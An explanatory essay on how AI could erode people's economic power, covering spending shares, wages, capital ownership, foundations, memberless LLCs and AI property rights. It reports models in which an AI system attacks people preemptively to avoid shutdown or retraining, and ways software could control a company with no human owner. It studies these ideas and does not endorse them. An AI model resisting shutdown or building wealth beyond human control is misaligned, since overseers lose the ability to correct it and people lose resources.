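Suppose a power station generates 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a month and sells all of it to households and to data centres that run AI systems. Households spend $70,000 a month and data centres spend $30,000. The price that sells all the electricity is therefore $100 per MWh, and households get 700 MWh. Now suppose the data centres spend more each year, while households keep spending $70,000 a month.

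| Household share of spending | Price per MWh | Electricity for households | Output needed for households to keep 700 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $100 | 700 MWh | 1,000 MWh |
| 50% | $140 | 500 MWh | 1,400 MWh |
| 30% | $233 | 300 MWh | 2,333 MWh |
| 10% | $700 | 100 MWh | 7,000 MWh |

Households end up with a seventh of the electricity they used to get, although they spend as much as before and the station's manager has nothing against them.

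The last column shows why a small share of spending doesn't have to make people poor. With only 10% of the spending, households would get as much electricity as they started with if the station's output grew sevenfold, and more, 1,000 MWh, if it grew tenfold. Their share matters most for things nobody can make more of, such as land. Households and data centres may bid for the same fields, and growth elsewhere in the economy doesn't create more of them.

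The example also treats the data centres as rivals to people, which is only partly right. A data centre that buys electricity to answer households' questions is using the households' money to serve them. Nearly all business spending today ultimately serves people in this way. A shrinking human share matters when firms buy from each other and no person is the final customer, as in the production web Critch imagined.

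### Where people's money comes from

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's share of spending could shrink because people get most of their money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and by their figures about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI systems replace human labour, money will by default stop going to workers, who will then have less to spend.

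In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities become unaffordable even as the economy grows, and firms stop making resource-intensive goods for people. Entertainment might stay cheap, because it needs little besides computing.

Labour's share has already fallen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose narrower measure covers businesses outside farming, put it at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Much of the fall came before AI systems could do much work, so AI can't be the main cause.

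### Wages under automation

Automation doesn't have to lower wages, at least at first. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled several possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do every task a person can. If machines take over nine of the ten steps in baking bread, a baker who does only the last step can finish many more loaves a day, so her time becomes more valuable, provided there are enough machines to keep her busy. Once a machine can do the last step too, nobody will pay her more than it costs to run the machine.

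In their model, wages can rise indefinitely if there are always harder tasks that only people can do. If human tasks can only get so hard, wages collapse once machines can do all of them. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation moves faster than firms can build new equipment and displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified version in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people's purchasing power was safe.

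Wages also depend on what AI suppliers charge. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, modelled a company with a monopoly on an AI system that can do a particular job as well as a person. Since employers can use either, the price of the AI's work becomes the wage for the job. The company sets its price *P* according to

(*P* − *C*) / *P* = *M* / *ε*

where *C* is its cost and *ε* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. *M* is 1 for a company that wants only profit and 0 for one that cares only about making the total gains as large as possible.

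Suppose workers used to earn $20 an hour, the AI costs $10 an hour to run and *ε* is 4. A monopolist seeking profit would charge $13.33 an hour for the AI, so the workers would lose a third of their pay. If rival suppliers drove the price down to cost, the workers would get $10. Competition between AI suppliers helps everyone who buys from them, but it would reduce these workers' purchasing power more than a monopoly would.

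Lehr and Restrepo still recommend that a company with a social mission charge close to cost. They modeled 525 American jobs, assuming that an AI could do each one for half the cost. Consumers' gains far outweighed concerns about who lost, partly because the losses did not fall mainly on low-paid workers. A company that cared mainly about avoiding disruption should charge more than a profit-seeking company at first, while workers adjusted. The model is less informative about an economy in which workers have no other jobs to move to. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

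### Would people pay more for human work?

People might keep some work even if AI could do it better, because customers want a person to do it. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with a market for simple computer games. Across three studies, 1,025 Americans took part as designers, players or both. Designers improved a basic game by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI working alone made other games by sending the same coding agent a single paragraph of instructions, and it couldn't test the result.

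Players tried each game and named the most they would pay to play it instead of the basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for games the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games designed by people. The AI's games also beat those of 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, though by a smaller margin. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the professionals had predicted that their own games would sell for 17 cents more than the AI's.

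Conlon and Schwardmann told some players who had designed each game and told others nothing. Across the studies, players offered more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, by 6.8 cents when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Chance could easily produce the gap between those two figures. Players who weren't told couldn't guess which games humans had designed. In one version, players learned that the human designer would receive whatever they offered, and this made no difference either.

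This is good evidence that a label saying "human-made" won't save every kind of creative work. But the games took minutes to make and people played them for about a minute, so players had no chance to get to know a designer. Someone choosing a nurse, a teacher or a regular baker may care much more about dealing with a person. Sam Altman has argued that people's concern for other people gives humans a lasting advantage over AI.

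Even a strong preference for human work would mainly move money between people. If a landlord pays a pianist, who then pays a baker, the three together have no more to spend on electricity than before. Human work raises people's combined share only if AI-run firms pay for it. The preference could still do a lot to spread income from the few who own machines to the many who don't.

### Who owns the machines

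*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that someone still receives the income. If AI systems earn no wages, all of it goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and shares in firms), nearly all of whom are people today. People who don't understand the new economy could ask an AI system to invest for them.

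AI systems that earn wages may not have much to spend either. Suppose an AI worker earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour in computing. Firms would gain by running more copies until pay fell to about $2. The copies would then spend all their pay on computing and have nothing left to bid against people for other goods. One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. Yet some companies earn more than their costs, invest the surplus and build a lasting lead.

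If the critic is right, people as a whole could keep their purchasing power while most individuals lost theirs. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, about 58% of American families owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. But the richest 10% of households hold close to 90% of all shares by value, and the poorer half hold about 1%.

Suppose a town of ten households has an income of $100, made up of $60 in wages, which they share equally, and $40 from capital. One household owns 90% of the capital, so it receives $42 and the other nine receive $58 between them. If wages fall to $5 and capital income rises to $95, the rich household receives $86 and the other nine share $14. People still do all the spending, but firms now have much more reason to please the one household than the other nine. The town's income would have to grow about fourfold before the nine were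 as well off as they had been. In reality, capital is somewhat less concentrated than this, because it includes houses as well as shares.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that extra machines have so far made workers more valuable, which has limited how far owners could pull ahead. Once machines can replace workers, they argue, that limit disappears, and people who start with more capital and save more of their income keep gaining. They think only a steeply progressive global tax on capital would stop inequality from growing.

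In the comments under the critic's post, Kulveit doubted that owning shares would protect even those who have them:

- It is hard to choose a portfolio that follows the whole economy while the economy is changing radically. A reply on his behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2025.
- Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings can recover if they can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry.
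- Income can flow to people in name only. Britain collects its taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them.

The critic answered that the ban on investing would also apply to AI systems, so it would favour the people allowed to invest rather than AI. Another commenter pointed out that British kings lost their powers through rebellions and threats of rebellion, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of control. The replies give better support for the claim that some people will stay rich than for the claim that most will. Another worry is that an AI-run firm could keep buying computing power it doesn't need and record this as a business expense, so the money would never reach its owners. The critic found this idea interesting. Such spending would also make the firm harder to tax.

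### Rival AIs bidding for people's help

Competition might also protect people's share if AI-run firms need things that only people can provide, because rival firms should bid against each other for those things. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this idea with a model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI leaves people resources only because their help raises its output. If it could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without them, it will leave them a share of at most 1 − *θ*. When several AIs compete for people's help, they bid the human share up to that limit.

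People can be as well off as before AI with only some of the resources, because AI makes each unit more productive. If each unit yields five times as much, a fifth of the resources is enough. If the AI could produce half its output alone, rival AIs would offer people up to 50% of the resources, leaving them much better off than before. If it could produce 80% alone, people would get 20% and be exactly as well off as before. At 90% they would get half of what they needed, and at 100% they would get nothing, however many AIs were bidding. Growth reduces the share people need, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to provide that share.

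People also compete with each other. If the AI can get the same help from any of several groups, those groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, can demand more. In Mohseni's model, a small group could therefore stay well off long after most people had lost their bargaining power.

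The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful, because the amount of computing power is limited. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth $500 in designing medicines, and in that hour it could bake as much bread as a person bakes in ten hours. A bakery would have to pay $500 for the AI's hour, so it could pay a person up to $50 an hour for the same bread. But Smith grants that if energy can be turned into more computing power, it could be profitable to take that energy away from people, as the data centres did in the power station example. Mohseni replies that even if human work keeps some value, it may be worth less than people need.

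Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. In the model, the AI also has goals and resources of its own. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni notes, the outcome depends on how much the people who control it care about everyone else. An AI that doesn't want what people have would also have no reason to take it.

### Taxes, transfers and honest advice

Governments could restore most people's purchasing power by taxing whoever receives the income. In the town of ten households, a 50% tax on the rich household's $86, shared equally among all ten, would leave the other nine with about $53 in total, close to the $58 they had before. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that if AI causes mass unemployment, wealth taxes and a basic income would be needed, partly so that people could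 still buy what AI produces.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this makes people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. They compare the situation to that of rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position, and might not need many human soldiers or police either.

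The comparison is a warning, not a forecast. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil was found. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. The critic proposes making payments harder to withdraw by taxing AI to give everyone a stake in the stock market and letting them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a yearly government decision, though the state would still have to protect their ownership.

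The critic also doubts that political leaders and company bosses would let themselves lose power. There are few of them, and if AI systems are aligned, truthful AI advisers could warn them in time and help them agree on a remedy. One reply was that leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Another was that a leader might knowingly agree to let an AI take over in a century in exchange for wealth and power until then, and that rivals may fail to agree on how to split the gains from cooperating.

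The critic then tried to build the strongest case for the paper's side, a scenario in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings and come to believe their own reassurances. The critic found this more convincing than expected but still thought it much less likely than power ending up with a few people, or AI systems seeking power themselves.

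The critic suggests waiting to address much of the problem until it appears, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and AI systems could help. But the remedies may be easier to adopt early. Mohseni recommends securing binding commitments while people can still halt the development of more independent AI, since any later deal would reflect the AI's stronger position. The same reasoning applies to a tax or a shared investment fund, because voters who still earn wages can strike and their government still needs their taxes.

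## Does profit serve people when the owners are not human?

Shared investment funds and taxes on capital would spread the profits of AI-run firms among more people, but only if those profits belong to people or governments can tax them. An AI-run firm could have a nonhuman owner, such as a company without members, a software-controlled fund or, if the law changed, an AI system.

### Buyers' gains and owners' gains

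Apart from paying wages, a firm benefits people in two ways. Buyers gain when a product is worth more to them than its price, and owners receive the profit.

Suppose a loaf costs $4 to make, including an ordinary return on the money invested. At $4 the town buys 4,000 loaves a month, and each extra dollar on the price cuts sales by 1,000. Buyers would have paid $2 more per loaf on average, so they gain $8,000 a month. A lone bakery makes the most profit at $6, where it sells 2,000 loaves and buyers gain an average of $1 on each.

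| | Buyers' gain | Owner's profit | People's gain with a human owner | People's gain with a non-human owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep the price at $4 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| One bakery charges $6 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |

Under monopoly, people lose a quarter of the gain if a person owns the bakery and three quarters if no person does. Competition therefore matters much more when owners aren't human. Even under competition, the ordinary return on the ovens and the building goes to the owner, who can reinvest it.

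### Firms that nobody owns

Some large companies already have no owners in the usual sense. The founder gives a controlling stake to an enterprise foundation, a non-profit that nobody owns, and a self-appointed board runs the foundation according to a charter. Such foundations control the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Thomsen and Rose note that these foundations have no members and that nobody can dissolve them.

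Economists expected foundation-owned companies to do badly. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in the 1980s that directors who can't keep any profit have little reason to watch managers closely. Outsiders also can't take over a badly run company against the foundation's wishes.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared 296 listed firms from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them controlled by foundations. The foundation-controlled firms had a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than similar firms owned by families or investors. The stock market also valued them more highly relative to their assets. During the financial crisis they seemed to cut fewer jobs, although that estimate was imprecise.

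Founders are more likely to give a foundation a thriving company than a failing one, so selection may explain some of the lead. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average and that the lead did not fade. They don't claim that foundations are better owners. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations helped fund the research, which is another reason for caution.

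Other evidence is less favorable to foundation ownership. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned firms had somewhat weaker financial results than comparable family firms and gave employees more influence. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) found results comparable to those of other private companies. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) concludes that efficient business needs the profit motive less than people commonly assume, but that converting every firm to foundation ownership would be a bad idea.

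A firm can probably serve its customers about as well when no owner gets rich from it. Outside shareholders, who own part of each listed company, don't seem to be the reason. Schröder and Thomsen found that the return on assets of foundations' unlisted companies was about 3.4 percentage points higher than that of their listed companies.

This supports the optimists only on the gain to buyers. People sit on the foundations' boards and manage the companies, and the charters usually name a human purpose. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, spends its profits on scientific research, according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. So the profit still reaches people, though not as dividends to an owner.

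A purpose trust comes closer to having no human beneficiary. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a goal instead, which someone the founder appoints can enforce in court. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, put the voting shares into a purpose trust and gave the other shares, about 98% of the company, to a non-profit that fights environmental damage.

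A founder could try to set up a trust whose only purpose is to expand an AI system's computing capacity. Under a model law that many American states follow, such a trust can last 21 years at most, and a court can remove money it doesn't need for that purpose. Some states have dropped the time limit.

### Why some people end up as owners

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found it striking that self-appointed boards had controlled successful companies for so long. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Hansmann had explained why ownership usually falls to one group, such as investors, workers, customers or suppliers. Each group that deals with a firm can either own it or rely on contracts, and he argued that the arrangement with the lowest total cost tends to survive.

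Suppose a district has 100 farmers and one dairy. If investors own the dairy, farmers who fear low milk prices keep smaller herds, which costs $50,000 a year, and the investors spend $10,000 watching the managers. If the farmers own it, they lose $20,000 a year to meetings and arguments and pay $15,000 more for loans. Farmer ownership costs $35,000 a year, compared with $60,000 for investor ownership. Cost differences like this are why many dairies are cooperatives. Non-profits tend to appear where customers can't judge what they are getting.

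The same reasoning has an uncomfortable implication for AI-run firms. An AI manager that owned its firm would not need to be monitored on an owner's behalf or hold shareholder meetings. AI systems currently have no savings and cannot legally own anything. If both of those changed, ownership by AI systems might sometimes be the cheapest arrangement, and competition would then favour it. But Hansmann's calculation includes only costs to those who deal with the firm, and omits costs to others, such as neighbours who breathe its smoke.

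Human owners sometimes do care about the neighbour. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued against Friedman's advice to managers on these grounds. Friedman assumed that a company can make money and let its owners do good with it, but they replied that preventing harm is often much cheaper than repairing it.

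If 100 people own the bakery equally, a $5,000 filter that would prevent $20,000 of smoke damage costs each of them $50. An owner will vote for the filter if she would give up more than a quarter of a cent to spare strangers a dollar of harm, because her $50 helps prevent $20,000 of damage. If she took the $50 as a dividend and gave it to the neighbours, it would cover only $50 of damage.

Hart and Zingales therefore wanted shareholders to vote on such questions. But they also saw that if a bidder who plans to remove the filter offers a higher price for the shares, each owner may sell, because her few shares won't decide the outcome.

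An owner that gave no weight to people's welfare would vote for the filter only if it was profitable. A non-human owner could give people's welfare some weight only if its developers had managed to train that concern into it. Foundations that own companies show that a charter can partly replace an owner's conscience. Schröder and Thomsen cite their earlier finding that these companies score higher on environmental and social measures.

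### A company without members

American law may already allow a firm without human owners. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argued that software could gain many of the practical powers of a legal person through a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form of business whose owners are called members. His method has four steps:

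1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
4. The person withdraws, and the company has no members.

The company can then own property, sign contracts and sue. The software isn't itself a legal person, but it decides what the company does. According to Häusermann's summary of the idea in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, the company can also own the software that runs it.

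A company without members may not be able to last. The uniform act that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without any members, and lawyers disagree about whether an operating agreement can override this. Bayern (2019) argued that the question hardly matters, because a company could have thousands of members and require them to act unanimously, which would leave them unable to do anything in practice. He added that a company formed in a state that allows LLCs without members could probably operate elsewhere too, because courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

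The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that companies controlled by algorithms would be especially useful to criminals, since nobody could be jailed. He doubted that states would stop such companies, because states compete for registration fees.

If Bayern is right, requiring every company to have a human member would achieve little. A more useful rule would require that some identifiable person can stop the company and that people receive its profits.

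### The law in 2026

AI systems have no legal rights of their own under American law. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma House passed such a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

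Bans on AI personhood change little immediately, but they prevent judges from recognizing AI systems as persons. Ehrett (2026), a critic of AI personhood, thinks in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that courts could otherwise do so by analogy with existing law. Corporations already own property and sign contracts without being conscious. Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

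AI Frontiers points out that none of the four laws settles whether software may run a company that is a legal person. Bayern's company might therefore be legal even in a state that bans AI personhood. The bans do rule out the simplest kind of non-human owner, an AI system that holds shares in its own name.

### Would property rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that refusing AI systems any rights is the more dangerous choice. They are concerned with systems of roughly human ability that have goals people don't share. Such a system might be strong enough to resist control but not certain to win.

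A developer that owns such a system has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. A system that expects this has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining the system as an attack by people, and give these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
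| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

Courts can enforce small bargains, however. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could seize by attacking. To make such trades, AI systems would need the right to make contracts, own what they earn, and sue anyone who damages them.

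The calculation treats a gain in ten years as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that counting later gains for less would generally just mean that more trades are needed to make trading better than attacking, but more trades aren't always enough. At an interest rate of 10% a year, an endless series of daily trades is worth about 11,500 today, more than attacking. Weekly trades are worth only about 1,640, so attacking is worth more however long the trading lasts. The figures are invented, but for trade to beat attacking, it has to be frequent or valuable enough compared with what an attacker could take.

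Peace is also only one of two stable outcomes in Salib and Goldstein's model, because neither side wants to be trading when the other attacks. They think granting AIs rights would help here too, by signaling that people intend to trade.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had similar abilities, and each had things to sell that the other wanted.

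Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if people have nothing left to offer, or if an AI system becomes powerful enough to win while losing almost nothing. Peace might also leave people with little. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20% of resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each would expect 40% from fighting and accept any larger share in peace. If the AI side had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 76% and people only 4%. People would then prefer almost any peace deal to war, even one that left them with 5%.

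Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives another reason to expect restraint. AI systems with property would want to preserve the legal system that protects it, and each would fear that if others began seizing property, its own might be next. He adds that developers would have to persuade their AI systems to pay for training with part of their wages, which would give developers a stronger incentive to solve alignment.

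In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) and Assadi discuss a historical counterexample. British settlers in Tasmania took the island from its Aboriginal people while continuing to respect one another's property. AI systems might similarly protect one another's property but not people's.

The most common objection to giving AI systems rights is that they could legally build up wealth and power. AI Frontiers takes this seriously but notes that a sufficiently powerful system might do so without any legal status. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems keep their rights only if they didn't use their wealth to become more able to harm people. That could be hard to enforce, since the same data centre could be used to design vaccines or plan an attack.

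### From 1% to half of all capital

A non-human owner could come to hold most of the economy by spending less of its returns than people do, without attacking anyone or running better firms. Suppose all capital earns 8% a year. People spend part of that on living, so their capital grows by 5%. A non-human owner that starts with 1% of all capital spends nothing, so its capital grows by the full 8%.

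If its starting share is *s*, its growth rate is *g* and everyone else's is *h*, it holds half of all capital after

ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years

Here that is ln 99 / ln(1.08/1.05), or about 163 years. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, at 30% a year for the non-human owner and 20% for everyone else, it would take about 57 years.

| Growth of the non-human owner and of everyone else | Share after 25 years | Share after 50 years | Share after 100 years | Years to reach half |
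|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 5% | 2% | 4% | 14% | 163 |
| 30% and 20% | 7% | 36% | 97% | 57 |

At the slower rates, the share would take a generation to reach 2%, so voters might see little reason to act. People would also be getting richer, since capital that grows by 5% a year doubles about every 14 years. But the non-human owner could increasingly outbid them for land.

If people sold their firms to AI systems, their share of wealth would fall because they would spend some of their money while the AI buyers reinvested all of theirs. The sale itself wouldn't lower their share, since someone who sells a bakery at a fair price receives the value of its future profits in cash.

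Several things could break this projection.

A 37.5% tax on the non-human owner's profits would cut the growth of its wealth from 8% to 5% and hold its share at 1%. Taxing everyone's profits at that rate would also slow the growth of people's wealth, unless the government gave them the revenue and they saved some of it.

A large owner eventually runs out of good investments, so its returns fall. If the non-human owner earned 8% only until it held a tenth of all capital and 5% after that, its share would stop growing at a tenth, after about 85 years. But a fall in everyone's returns would make little difference. If all capital earned 3% and people spent all of their income from it, the non-human owner would still hold half of all capital in about 155 years.

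Firms go bankrupt and investments fail. If there were many non-human owners and one in a hundred lost everything each year, the group would need about 254 years to reach half.

**Expropriation.** Governments have acted against owners that never die. From 1279, English law restricted gifts of land to the Church, which kept its land permanently and so never made the payments due when an ordinary landholder died. In the 1530s Henry VIII began seizing the monasteries and their estates.

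Foundations are long-lived owners with no family to support, and they have not taken over any economy, which offers some reassurance about other non-human owners. But foundations give away much of their income and most exist to look after one company, and other non-human owners might do neither.

Seizing AI systems' property would also undermine the bargain Salib and Goldstein propose, because a system that expected to lose its property would have less reason to remain peaceful. A tax announced in advance would do less damage.
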